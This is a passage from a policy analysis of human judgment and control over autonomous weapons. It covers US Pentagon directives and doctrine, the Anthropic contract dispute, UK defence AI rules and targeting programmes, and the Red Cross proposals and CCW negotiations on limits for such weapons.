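| Attack the ten tanks that another drone has tracked throughout | Those ten tanks | Probably semi-autonomous |
| Attack any tank of that model in the area | A model and an area | Autonomous |

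Suppose the circle also contains five other tanks, two of them friendly. If each of ten drones in the last row picks one of the 15 tanks at random, then on average 1.3 of them aim at a friendly one. If all 15 belong to the enemy, hitting a tank outside the original formation is militarily harmless and usually lawful, since any enemy tank is a legitimate target. The Pentagon's categories are therefore stricter than the law here, because a brigade commander can't order the attack in the last row, even if it is lawful, unless senior officials have approved the drones for autonomous use.

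Jamming rules out the second row, and probably the third unless the drones can communicate with each other. A commander who expects jamming has to decide before launch whether to use an approved autonomous weapon or accept that the mission will fail if the tanks move. The directive does not allow the commander to improvise a wider search once the drones are on their way.

### Whether a person has to be in the loop

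The 2023 directive sets out how to get an autonomous weapon approved and does not use the phrase "in the loop". On its plain text, such a weapon can operate with nobody in the loop if the reviewers agree that its users can exercise enough judgment at other times. Just Security also reads the standard as not requiring operators to be in constant control.

Officials have described the policy differently. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the department states that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". This is accurate only if launching a weapon counts as being in its loop. By that definition, Harpy also has a person in the loop, and the phrase no longer distinguishes degrees of autonomy.

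The statement may still be true of what American forces do. According to Just Security, the natural reading is that the United States does not currently authorize fully autonomous offensive weapons, and there is no known report that it has deployed one, but the department has never directly said that it does not authorize them. A commander planning for next year needs to know what is permitted, which may differ from current practice.

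A rule that always kept a person in the loop would be simpler, but it would forbid Patriot's automatic mode against a missile salvo while still allowing a 20-second approval of a name on a list. The better criticism of the directive concerns the word "appropriate".

Just Security notes that the term "appropriate levels of human judgment" has no formal or agreed definition. Officials weigh the weapon's function, the time available, the surroundings and the ways the weapon might fail. Two reviewers could apply these factors properly to a drone that hunts air-defence radars and still disagree. One might find the level of judgment appropriate because such radars are nearly always military, while the other might find it inappropriate because nobody will have seen the surroundings for up to nine hours. The directive has no rule for settling the disagreement.

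Engineers can test a weapon against some parts of the standard by checking whether it stops at its boundary, whether operators can predict what it will do next, and whether decoys fool it. These tests cover only the weapon's behavior, which is one of five things a commander needs to understand before using force. For the other four, the directive mostly relies on the law of war and the rules of engagement. It sets no limit on how old the last human look at a target can be.

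No single number would suit both an empty ocean and a city, but the department could set different numbers for different surroundings, or publish examples of what reviewers have accepted and refused. Even two or three anonymized decisions would give commanders a better idea of what the word means than they have now.

### The dispute with Anthropic

In January 2026 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to make AI suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Anthropic, whose model Claude is part of Maven, rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Bloomberg reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the technology was not yet reliable enough for such weapons and that people should make the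 final decision to use force. The department holds that the operator and the chain of command are responsible for lawful use, not the software. In February and March it took what the Arms Control Association calls unprecedented coercive actions against the company. An appeals court has upheld the blacklisting, according to a headline accompanying C4ISRNET's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026). By late October Anthropic had asked the full court to rehear its challenge to the Pentagon's label of "supply chain risk", as The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* notes. There is a fair case that a supplier should not decide how a country fights, but a Pentagon win in court would not refute Amodei's technical claim about reliability. If suppliers can't set limits, the limits have to come from the department's own rules,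 above all the directive.

### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

Joint targeting doctrine sets out how American forces decide what to fire at. The Pentagon approved a new edition in April without announcing it, and Bloomberg reported on it in June. The new edition is not classified, but the latest public one dates from 2018, so outsiders know the revision only from Bloomberg's quotations.

A new chapter on the future of targeting describes an expected move from today's systems, in which a human initiates actions, to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of war and the progress of adversaries "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". These statements do not authorize any particular weapon. The Joint Staff told Bloomberg that the revision followed a process lasting several years. It is unclear whether the Iran war,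 including the strike on the school at Minab, influenced it.

Moving from approval to monitoring changes what happens when people run out of time. As an illustration, suppose software proposes 100 targets, five of them wrong, and the staff can examine only 60 before the deadline. Suppose also that they catch four out of five errors and never reject a good target.

| | Good targets struck | Wrong targets struck |
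|---|---|---|
| A person must approve each strike | 57 | 0.6 |
| Strikes go ahead unless a person stops them | 95 | 2.6 |

Under approval, the force does not strike the 40 targets that nobody examined, while under monitoring it strikes them all, hitting 38 correct targets and two wrong ones. If the targets are missiles on their way to a base, each one left alone may kill people, so monitoring is clearly better. If they are buildings, most of the 40 can wait a day for review.

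The table also favors monitoring by assuming that people catch as many errors while watching as while approving. Experiments on people who supervise automation give reasons to doubt that assumption.

The doctrine warns that the military must "exercise caution to avoid over-reliance on AI output without human oversight", and an appendix on the history of automation in targeting adds that automation does not replace human thinking. The doctrine also states that relying exclusively on AI raises serious moral and legal dilemmas that call for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but Bloomberg found no such guidelines in the document. Commanders remain responsible for priorities, effects and timing, whatever tool they use.

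The new edition also has more on reducing civilian harm, and it gives AI the useful job of comparing data from several sources to check whether a target record is true. This use counters over-reliance, provided the sources are independent. On the day of Bloomberg's report, the Pentagon announced new AI targeting tools that would continuously scan intelligence and give commanders options, and said the tools would not select or strike targets autonomously, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon sees broader role for AI in setting military targets*.

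There is a gap between this doctrine and the directive. If software initiates a strike and a conventional missile carries it out while a person watches, together they do what an autonomous weapon does, but the software alone is not a weapon, and the missile only flies to the target it receives. CSIS has proposed treating the whole chain, from sensor to strike, as a weapon system. This would close the gap and bring the software into senior review, but it would also bring in much ordinary planning software unless the department drew the boundary carefully.

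### NSPM-11 and the missing update

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers AI in national security. It gave the defense secretary, whom the administration now calls the Secretary of War, until 3 September (90 days) to issue an updated Directive 3000.09, and required a review every year after that.

The memorandum aims to adopt AI faster and remove unnecessary barriers, but also to adopt only AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. These aims conflict when a weapon loses its link. The White House defines controllability as being able to monitor a system's operation and results and to correct it as needed, and nobody can monitor or correct a drone after its link has failed. A strict reading of this definition would limit AI-guided weapons under jamming more tightly than the 2023 directive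 does. The words "as needed" also allow a looser reading, in which it is enough to study the results afterwards and fix the software before the next mission.

The order to update the directive mentions the chain of command and operational authorities but not human judgment, though it does not tell the department to drop that standard. *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, by Vinh Nguyen and Michael Horowitz, assesses a memorandum that places accountability for AI within the military chain of command, not with outside regulators. Commanders can carry that responsibility well only if they know what their weapons will do, which makes the directive's training requirements more important.

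A week after the order, Gallego (2026), a US senator, wrote to Hegseth about the risks that a rapid update would pose to American troops, allies and partners. He asked how the department would reduce those risks if a revision sped up fielding, shortened testing, or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment. His concern about testing has a basis in the Patriot shootdowns, where broad classification criteria and poor training contributed to the deaths of friendly aircrews.

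By early December, three months after the deadline, no report had emerged that the department had issued the update. The department may still have met the deadline, because it could have finished a text without announcing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine. The latest publicly known version dates from January 2023. Until a newer one appears, commanders have a published directive built around human judgment and an unpublished doctrine that anticipates AI acting first.

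### Faster approvals

Meanwhile, Hegseth has been shortening the procedures around the directive. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a memorandum on counter-drone weapons that he signed on 28 September. Under it, lawyers should finish a weapon review within 10 days of receiving the information they need. Services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk, and anyone who refuses a request must sign an explanation. Commanders must weigh the danger of delay alongside the danger of using the system.

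Counter-drone defence is the right place to start, because attacks come fast and the target has no crew. The department also said that the memorandum does not change the rules on operational use. Counting delay as a risk is sound, because a base without defences can lose people while an office reviews the paperwork. But the memorandum asks for a signed explanation of a refusal, so a reviewer who has doubts and ten days to decide may find it easier to approve.

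A survey by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, suggests that developers already follow the department's softer rules unevenly. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that the GAO questioned officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, some of which identify targets. Four said their requirements did not align with the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after it was fielded. By February, the office that helps teach the principles had filled three of its ten authorized posts.

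Ten projects are a small sample, and some were at an early stage. The principles are also guidance from a memo, as the GAO's review director stressed. But when an autonomous weapon goes through senior review, officials must verify before fielding that a monitoring regime is in place. If some of the three projects are such weapons, someone will have to work out how to monitor them before soldiers receive them.

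### Autonomous Warfare Command

The largest change to the American system is still a plan. On 30 September, Hegseth announced a command that would bring the military's scattered drone efforts together under a four-star officer. Project Agincourt, a team led by Owen West and Max Strasiser, is preparing it. Their memo of 30 November sets targets of 7 January for a commander nominee and 1 October 2027 for a first working version (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

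The president can create the command under existing law, but the Senate must confirm its commander, and the budget and buying powers Hegseth wants may need legislation, as National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* explains. A Senate committee has proposed a similar command that would have narrower powers to buy equipment and could run operational tests on its own authority. West and Strasiser wrote that if Congress does not act, the secretary can delegate powers he already has.

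In a letter of 19 October they promised to let competitions, exercises and combat performance decide which systems the military buys in quantity. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* reports that they also want each theatre commander to choose a different mix, since the Pacific and Europe pose different problems. Letting commanders choose makes sense because the risk from a weapon that searches for targets depends heavily on where it searches.

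Much will depend on what the competitions measure. The command's approved mission includes "winning the cost exchange", which means destroying expensive enemy equipment with cheap weapons. Operators cost money, so a contest scored on cost and hits will tend to favour weapons that need fewer of them. Like the Ukrainian trials in September, which also scored hits, such a contest would not measure how well users understand the situation. The military could compare this across weapons by testing them on a range with civilian traffic, friendly vehicles and a jammed link.

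The 2023 directive would also cover the new command only in part. Like every combatant command, it would have to follow the rules on using autonomous weapons. But the directive assigns the duties to test them, write doctrine for them and certify their operators to the military departments, Special Operations Command and the defense agencies. A new command that develops and buys its own weapons would not have those duties unless the department adds it when it updates the directive.

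## The United Kingdom: context-appropriate human involvement and the Digital Targeting Web

The American standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" has a close British counterpart. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) requires "context-appropriate human involvement in weapons which identify, select and attack targets". The ministry accepts either real-time human supervision of the weapon or human control through setting its operational parameters, such as where and for how long it may search.

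Under the second form, a commander who launches a drone that nobody can recall may still be sufficiently involved, as long as the limits suit the surroundings. The ministry wants to decide this case by case.

### Why the ministry avoids a fixed rule

The ministry's main example is a ship under attack from hypersonic missiles, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound. The ship's defences may have to open fire faster than a person can react, so a rule that always required live supervision could lead to the loss of the ship. The same reasoning supports Patriot's automatic mode.

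The example rules out only a requirement that a person watch or approve every shot. The ministry could require a person to approve every attack on a vehicle in a town and still let a ship fire automatically at missiles.

The ministry also argues that limits imposed early in a project would be "arbitrary, constraining and habitually out-dated" because the technology changes so quickly. It compares AI with electricity, where planners first decide what a major system should achieve and engineers then make the wiring safe. But the same drone with the same software may be acceptable over open sea and unacceptable over a town, so engineers can't settle at the design stage whether its use is acceptable.

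The ministry does not argue for more autonomy in general. It wrote that "more autonomous" does not necessarily mean "more capable", and its default is a team of people and machines. It thinks software can supply much of the speed and accuracy commanders want without taking over difficult judgments.

Under one of the ministry's five ethical principles, good decisions rest on "appropriate understanding of context by those making decisions", which comes close to what the U.S. Army calls situational understanding. But the detail is mostly about the machine's purpose, where it should not be used and how it might fail. The machine is only one of the five things a commander has to know about before using force, and the ministry leaves the other four to the law of war and ordinary military practice.

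### What Britain means by "fully autonomous"

Britain says it has no fully autonomous weapons and no intention of developing them. Yet the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology notes that Britain operates Phalanx, a gun system that automatically defends ships against incoming missiles and aircraft. The Pentagon would call this a supervised autonomous weapon.

The two statements are compatible because the ministry objects to weapons that select and attack targets *without context-appropriate human involvement*. Phalanx is not a weapon Britain has ruled out if the people who switch it on have set suitable limits. A drone like Harpy could also be acceptable if officials judged its limits tight enough. The pledge adds little to the standard because it applies to a weapon only once someone has decided that the human involvement is inadequate.

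### Duties for designers and commanders

The UK Ministry of Defence turned the principles into detailed instructions in November 2024 with *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, a Joint Service Publication that binds all three services. It covers software from early research to disposal. It applies to target recognition and tools that suggest courses of action as well as to weapons, so it covers targeting software that the American directive on autonomous weapons probably does not.

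Its central idea is the operational design domain, the conditions in which designers have shown that a system works acceptably. Most of the duties that matter to a commander follow from it.

| What the instructions require | What they leave open |
|---|---|
| State where people are involved and who is accountable, for every agreed context of use | How much involvement is enough |
| Bound the system's behaviour, for example by area, time or function | How wide the bounds may be |
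| Demonstrate safe behaviour when conditions fall outside the design | Whether "safe" means holding fire or carrying on |
| Monitor the surroundings at a "contextually appropriate rate" | Who watches, and how often |

If the context of use changes, the people responsible must re-examine how they exercise control. For example, they would need to reassess a missile approved for use against tank columns in a desert, as Brimstone originally was, before anyone fired it near a town.

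The instructions also address over-reliance on software. Where AI advises an operator, the project team should identify other sources of the same information and where they came from, so that it can judge how strongly the advice will influence the decision. The ministry used "should" here and reserved "must" for other duties. It was firmer on training, calling it essential that users, including the people who decide whether to employ a system, practise unusual cases that force them to fall back on other ways of working.

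If a system behaves outside acceptable bounds, its users must take it out of service until someone at the appropriate level has reviewed it. A commander would find this hard to do in battle. If a missile-defence battery had just shot down a friendly aircraft, for example, withdrawing it could leave troops exposed to the next missile. The ministry accepts elsewhere that ethical risks may have to be traded against military requirements, and makes a senior officer in each major defence organisation responsible for managing those trade-offs.

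Under another provision, a team replacing an existing method with AI may be able to show that the AI is "Globally At Least Equivalent", or as good overall as what it replaces. The experiments on automation suggest that a good average can hide the failures that matter most, so overall equivalence would not reassure a commander whose airspace is full of friendly aircraft.

Projects can also depart from a requirement they can't meet, provided they assess and manage the extra risk. The second part of the publication, which contains the method for assessing ethical risk, is not public. *AI Assurance in UK Defence* (Cockburn and Farrow, 2026) examines the practical difficulties of implementing the instructions.

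### Asgard and the Digital Targeting Web

While writing these rules, the ministry has been buying software to find and strike targets faster. In October 2024 it announced Asgard, a programme for the army. In January 2026 it named 26 companies, including Anduril, Helsing, BT and Deloitte, to work on Asgard for four years, according to Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems*. Their framework covers the "Decide" part of the ministry's "sense, decide, effect" cycle. The government wants a tenfold increase in the armed forces' lethality over ten years.

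The Digital Targeting Web is meant to connect sensors, decision-makers and weapons across land, sea and air. Noah Sylvia's *The UK's Digital Targeting Web* (2026), published by the London defence institute RUSI, reports that the government promised a first usable version in 2026 and the web itself in 2027. Sylvia finds strong foundations but gaps in putting the idea into practice. He recommends tests at realistic scale and wants the Ministry of Defence to balance assurance with operational pace by delivering secure software in small, repeated steps.

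Such a network could improve a commander's understanding. The company commander who took an enemy platoon for the front of the main attack would have done better with the reports his battalion commander had. But a network can also spread one mistake to everybody. If a drone's software labels a farm lorry as a missile launcher and the web passes on only the label, ten headquarters will see a launcher, and their agreement will not be evidence that the label is correct.

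The 2022 standard has a gap like the one in the American directive. It applies to weapons that identify, select and attack targets, but in a targeting web a different machine may do each of these. The 2024 instructions reduce this gap because they cover the software whether or not it belongs to a weapon.

### The minister's exceptions

At the end of May 2026 the Financial Times reported that defence officials were considering whether people must always choose targets. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) quotes one of them as saying that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop". Vesti.ru, a Russian state news site summarising the Financial Times article, attributes the remark to Al Carns, the armed forces minister.

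Carns's own position was more qualified. By that account, he said that people should be involved but that it must always be possible to remove them, and that AI might select targets in exceptional circumstances. The Bulgarian site Vesti.bg, drawing on the Guardian, also reports him saying that armed forces need to be able to take the human out of the loop when necessary. In *UK Military Looks At Allowing Lethal Strikes With Zero Human Intervention*, Barrientos contrasts these remarks with the government's assurance that it does not intend to develop fully autonomous weapons, but does not find the two contradictory.

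Carns's remarks depart less from the written policy than the headlines suggest. Since 2022 the ministry has allowed control through preset parameters, and its hypersonic example is already an exception of the kind he described. An exception for attack would be new, such as letting a drone choose which vehicle to strike after jamming cuts its link. It is unclear from his published remarks whether he meant this, or who would declare circumstances exceptional.

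The argument about adversaries is also incomplete. An enemy that doesn't require human approval may fire sooner, but that gives Britain a reason to skip approval only for targets that can't wait. The UK Government had drawn a different conclusion from the prospect of unscrupulous enemies. Its *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee* said that Britain was working with allies on norms for military AI and on ways to identify illegal or unethical uses and hold the users to account.

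Sir David Omand, a former head of the signals-intelligence agency GCHQ, makes a better case for change. In 2014 he chaired a University of Birmingham commission that doubted whether autonomous weapons could tell civilians from fighters or judge proportionality. But according to Vesti.bg, he now thinks AI can weigh the factors a drone operator weighs, including whether the target is legitimate and whether civilians would die, within a moral framework that people design and adjust. He expects people to supervise such systems without authorising each attack.

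Software might well apply such a framework more consistently than a tired operator, but only to the information it has. A program with perfect rules on proportionality would still have approved the strike in Minab if its records listed the school as part of a naval base and it had no data showing that children were inside.

Carns's remarks may not survive as policy. Over the summer, Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister, and the post of defence secretary passed from John Healey to Dan Jarvis and then to Wes Streeting (Drone Wars UK, *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes*, 2026).

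### "Autonomous by default, human by exception"

In November 2026 the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a London newsroom, published slides from a freedom of information release that described a targeting system as "autonomous by default, human by exception". Carns had described the reverse, with human choice as the norm and machine choice as the exception.

The slogan appears on a slide rather than in an order, and on its own it does not establish which steps would be autonomous. Automatically sending a drone's picture to the right headquarters is far less dangerous than automatically releasing a missile. If the slogan covers the decision to strike, a commander's understanding would depend on how the exceptions work.

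Somebody has to decide in advance which targets need a person's approval. A designer might make the software refer a target to a person whenever its confidence falls below some level. A commander might add places or kinds of target that always need approval. Rules of engagement set at a higher level can also require it, as they did for Brimstone in Afghanistan.

Suppose the system handles 1,000 targets in a day, 20 of them wrong, and refers 50 to an officer. If eight of the wrong targets are among those 50 and the officer catches four out of five of them, the officer stops about six errors and about 14 wrong targets are struck. Even a perfect officer would miss the other 12 because the system never referred them, so the person who wrote the referral rule has more influence over the result than the officer.

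A wider rule helps but leaves less time for each case. If the system refers 200 targets, including 16 of the wrong ones, the same officer would stop about 13 errors instead of six. But over a 12-hour shift the officer would have under four minutes per case instead of 14, so in practice would probably catch a smaller share.

Noticing an exception is harder than defining one. The software can recognise only conditions its designers thought of and its sensors can detect, and the UK Ministry of Defence concedes in its 2024 instructions that nobody is likely to identify every input outside a design. The officer sees only what the software refers, so other people have to notice what it misses, such as a patrol that has watched families move into an empty barracks, or the American analyst whose note about the site in Minab never reached the official database. A system that runs by default needs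 a quick way for such people to stop it, even when they have no role in approvals.

Commanders who saw only the doubtful 5% of targets would also have a distorted picture of the battle. Without approving routine targets, they would be less able to learn what a normal day looks like and notice when it changes. Referrals are likely to increase when the enemy tries something new or civilians start to flee, so commanders would be busiest when the plan no longer fitted the situation.

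If the weapon holds fire when a referral goes unanswered, the exception protects the commander's judgment, but some targets escape. If the strike instead goes ahead after a set time, the officer, like a Patriot crew in automatic mode, has to intervene in time to stop it.

### Parliament and the charge of vagueness

*Proceed with Caution*, the December 2023 report of the Lords committee on AI in weapon systems, called for proper democratic oversight and asked the government to adopt an operational definition of autonomous weapons. The government declined to adopt a definition and, according to Computer Weekly's summary of its reply, argued that caution was already built into its whole approach. It has continued to say publicly that Britain has no intention of developing a fully autonomous weapon and that human involvement must suit the context.

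In *Killing By Code*, Drone Wars UK, which campaigns against armed drones, calls this position "vague to the point of meaninglessness" and says that nobody can know how the policy will work in practice. This is a fair criticism of the 2022 wording because, as with the American standard, two officials could apply it properly to the same weapon and reach opposite decisions.

This criticism is less fair to the 2024 instructions, because an inspector can check whether a project has written down who is accountable in each context, what bounds the system must keep to and how it behaves beyond them. But the inspector would normally be someone inside the ministry. The ministry's AI Ethics Advisory Panel, which includes academics and a campaigner, could offer a partial outside view, but it has no power to make decisions, and by June 2022 it had played no part in the policy on lethal autonomous weapons.

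Chris Cole, the director of Drone Wars UK, went further, telling Computer Weekly that faster targeting will "inevitably" mean more civilian casualties. That is too strong, because an army could use the time that software saves to check who is near the target. However, the demand for tenfold lethality makes it more likely to use that time to attack more targets. Casualty figures would help settle this, but in *Autonomous military targeting*, written for the charity Action on Armed Violence, Overton (2026) criticises the ministry for failing to record civilian harm. Without such records, ministers could not tell Parliament whether the human involvement they judged appropriate was enough.

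## Limits on targets, area and time: the Red Cross proposal and the UN talks

The British standard lets a commander control a weapon by setting its parameters before launch, but leaves open how tight they must be. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a treaty to settle part of that question. The treaty would ban some autonomous weapons and limit what the others may attack, where, for how long and how many times.

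A human supervisor helps only while the radio link holds and there is time to react. Limits on targets, area and time still apply if the link is lost, because the commander sets them before launch. They also narrow the range of situations the weapon can meet, so the commander's knowledge at launch covers a larger share of them, even though the limits add nothing to that knowledge.

### Controls on the weapon, its surroundings and its users

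Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020), in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, worked out a framework for such limits in a joint project of the Red Cross and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). To make up for what the user of an autonomous weapon can't know at launch, they propose three kinds of control:

- Controls on the weapon's parameters restrict its task, type of target, area, duration and effects. They also include a fail-safe and a way to deactivate it.
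- Controls on the environment mean using the weapon only where there are no civilians, or keeping civilians out while it operates.
- Controls through human–machine interaction let a person supervise the weapon and step in.

A force can often use one of these controls to make up for the lack of another. After the Patriot shootdowns, the Defense Science Board recommended return corridors, a control on the environment meant to keep friendly aircraft away from automatic fire. The crew of a laser-guided Brimstone relies on supervision. Harpy's user does not supervise the weapon and depends mostly on the narrow type of target it attacks.

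Boulanin and colleagues describe three difficulties that autonomous weapons create for anyone applying the law of war. The law requires value judgments, such as whether expected civilian harm is excessive, while the weapon works from sensor readings and a stored target profile. The context can change after launch, for example when enemy troops leave a house and it stops being a military target. The user may also be unable to predict the weapon's effects, especially if it keeps learning after activation.

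Experts at a 2019 workshop for the project disagreed about whether better technology could overcome these difficulties. Some thought a more sophisticated weapon would need less control from its user during an attack. Others thought the law requires people to make these judgments however good the weapon is. Both groups accepted the three kinds of control as a minimum, so a commander can apply those controls without settling the dispute.

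The framework also gives commanders a reason to want limits even if the humanitarian argument doesn't persuade them. Autonomy puts more distance, in time, space and understanding, between the decision to use force and its consequences, which makes command and control harder. A commander who doesn't know where a searching drone may strike in the next hour can't safely send a patrol through the area or plan the next attack around it.

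The legal argument for limits depends partly on when an attack begins. Boulanin and colleagues hold that it begins when the user activates the weapon, because from then on anything in the area that fits the target profile is in danger. On this view, a nine-hour Harpy flight is a single attack, and the commander has to judge at launch whatever the drone may find in that time. That judgment becomes harder as the search gets longer and wider, so some limit on time and area follows from existing law. Others say the attack begins when the weapon detects or selects a target, when no person may be making a decision.

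### What the Red Cross wants to ban and to limit

The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) supports banning the use of autonomous weapons whose effects the user can't anticipate and limit as the law requires. It also supports banning weapons that people trigger by their presence or by matching a target profile, as a footstep sets off a landmine. The ICRC wants to limit all other autonomous weapons by type of target, duration, area, scale and situation of use.

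The limit on targets would allow attacks only on objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships. The law also permits attacks on ordinary objects that have become military through their location, purpose or use, but these can become civilian again. The ICRC gives the example of a bus that carries soldiers and returns to civilian service before the weapon strikes it.

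The Red Cross sees its proposed ban on unpredictable weapons as an application of existing law, which already forbids indiscriminate attacks. The proposed ban on targeting people and the restriction to objects that are military by nature go beyond existing law, and the Red Cross argues that a treaty without them would do little more than restate it.

### What each limit gains and costs

Each limit gives the commander one less thing to guess, but makes the weapon less useful for at least one of the needs that justify autonomy.

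| Limit | What the commander no longer has to guess | Operational need it costs |
|---|---|---|
| No weapons with unpredictable effects | How the weapon will behave | Working without a link, if the weapon must adapt to new decoys by itself |
| No targeting of people | Whether a person is a fighter, wounded or surrendering | Numbers, against infantry |
| Only objects that are military by nature | Whether the target is still military | Reach, against vehicles and buildings the enemy has borrowed |
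| Short duration | How much has changed since launch | Endurance |
| Small area | What else the weapon may find | Reach, against targets that move |
| Few engagements | Whether the first strikes went as intended | Numbers, and speed against a massed attack |
| Only places without civilians | Who is near the target | Protecting one's own soldiers in towns |
| Supervision and a way to switch off | What has happened since launch | Speed, and working without a link |

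The limits on time and area work together. Suppose a district is empty when the weapon arrives, and civilian vehicles then enter it at random, one every two hours on average. The chance that none has entered after *t* hours is

P = e^(−*t*/2)

This gives 92% after ten minutes, 78% after half an hour, 37% after two hours and about 1% after nine hours, Harpy's maximum. If the commander searches only a quarter of the district and traffic is spread evenly, the chance after nine hours rises to 32%. A commander who needs a long search can therefore regain some certainty by searching a smaller area, though this helps little against a target that drives away. Traffic also varies with the time of day, so a night search may be much safer than one in average traffic.

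A limit on engagements matters most when many weapons share the same software. Suppose a fault makes drones mistake a type of farm trailer for a rocket launcher, and a quarter of the objects they find are trailers. If 40 drones attack together, about ten hit trailers before anyone sees the result. If five go first, one or two probably hit trailers, and a commander who sees the wreckage in a reconnaissance picture can stop the other 35. The pause also gives the enemy time to move the real launchers. Such a limit would be too dangerous against incoming missiles.

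The ban on autonomously targeting people would seriously disadvantage a short-handed army like Ukraine's, whose enemy often attacks on foot. Pilots could still steer drones at soldiers, so the ban would remove only weapons that find soldiers by themselves. It would not protect a tank's crew, since an autonomous weapon used against tanks targets the vehicle and not the people inside.

The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could attack people without a serious risk of breaking the law. Even a strip between two armies with no civilians in it would contain wounded soldiers and soldiers trying to surrender. A defender of autonomy could answer that software may learn to recognise them, but better software would not address the ICRC's other concern, that police forces, armed groups and criminals would acquire such weapons.

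Restricting targets to objects that are military by nature would hamper forces most against insurgents in ordinary pickups, the kind of target for which the RAF had to put a person in control of Brimstone. The restriction would have ruled out attacks on the propane tanks that the Russian drone in Zaporizhzhia was apparently looking for. But it would not help prevent fratricide, because friendly tanks are also military by nature. Commanders would still need a narrower target profile or an area that friendly troops have left.

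### The expert group agrees on a description

Diplomats discuss these limits under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on mines, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and other arms. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so a single objection can block a proposal. They have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. In 2023 they asked a group of governmental experts to formulate the elements of an instrument, but did not decide whether it would be binding. The group adopted its report on 4 September 2026.

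After years of trying, the experts agreed on a working description of lethal autonomous weapons. On the last day the chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, put on record how the group understood it. According to a United Nations transcript, he said that a weapon fits the description because of what it can do, whatever its designers intended. A drone that can both attack a target its pilot designates and choose its own would count even when the crew uses only the first mode. An investigator would then have to find out what the software can do, which is usually easier than establishing which mode the crew chose.

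In den Bosch also explained the phrase "specific group of targets", which the text uses to distinguish these weapons from others. The people planning or carrying out the attack must have chosen the group themselves, for example by identifying a particular formation. If they specify only a class of objects and the system picks targets from it, the weapon is autonomous. This closely matches the Pentagon's distinction, but it leaves open what happens when the tanks in the chosen formation drive apart.

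### From meaningful human control to "control and human judgment"

Campaigners and many states have long asked for "meaningful human control". Diplomats took up the idea of human control early in the talks, and it shifted attention from the technology to people's role in using force, but states never agreed on what makes control meaningful. Boulanin and colleagues treated this phrase and the American "appropriate levels of human judgment" as expressing the same concern. Human Rights Watch, one of the campaigners, argued in its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) that the substance mattered more than the term.

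Drafts in 2025 used the compromise phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which appears in the CCW GGE on LAWS's *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025). *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, Reaching Critical Will's newsletter on the talks, lists a question the phrase raised about whether people could exercise control indirectly, before the system selects a target. If they could, a commander might meet the standard by choosing the right limits and then losing contact with the weapon.

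That question came back in the final week, when the wording changed to "control and human judgment". The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the debate, records why delegates cared about the word order. Israel supported the change because the older phrase could suggest that a person must keep controlling the weapon while it operates. The British delegate argued that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls a force needs. For example, software that stops a drone at the edge of its area is a control even though no person exercises it at that moment.

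Ireland proposed that people remain able to act on their judgment throughout a weapon's operation. Singapore objected that this was impossible in air defence, where threats arrive within seconds, too quickly for anyone to intervene meaningfully. The Red Cross took a middle position, saying that the law does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon but does require people to control its effects in the circumstances of a specific attack. Patriot's automatic mode could meet that test if its crew had kept friendly aircraft out of the area, while a drone searching a town for hours probably could not.

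In den Bosch, the chair, summarised the adopted text for delegates preparing the Review Conference, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The text requires control and human judgment to ensure compliance with the international law that applies in armed conflict, and it sets out measures for exercising them. Italy's delegate said people may exercise them directly or indirectly. In den Bosch also described a requirement that the use and anticipated effects of these weapons in different circumstances "can be understood". This requirement comes closer to the commander's problem than the older phrases do, but in his summary he did not specify who has to understand the effects, or how well.

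### What the text lost

Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the group cut references to predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability, ethics, and the design and development of weapons from earlier drafts. It names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on changes. The cuts to predictability and reliability matter most here, because the Red Cross had wanted a duty to make a weapon's selection of targets adequately predictable and reliable. Human Rights Watch campaigns for a treaty and had reason to stress the cuts, but Austria's delegate also complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute.

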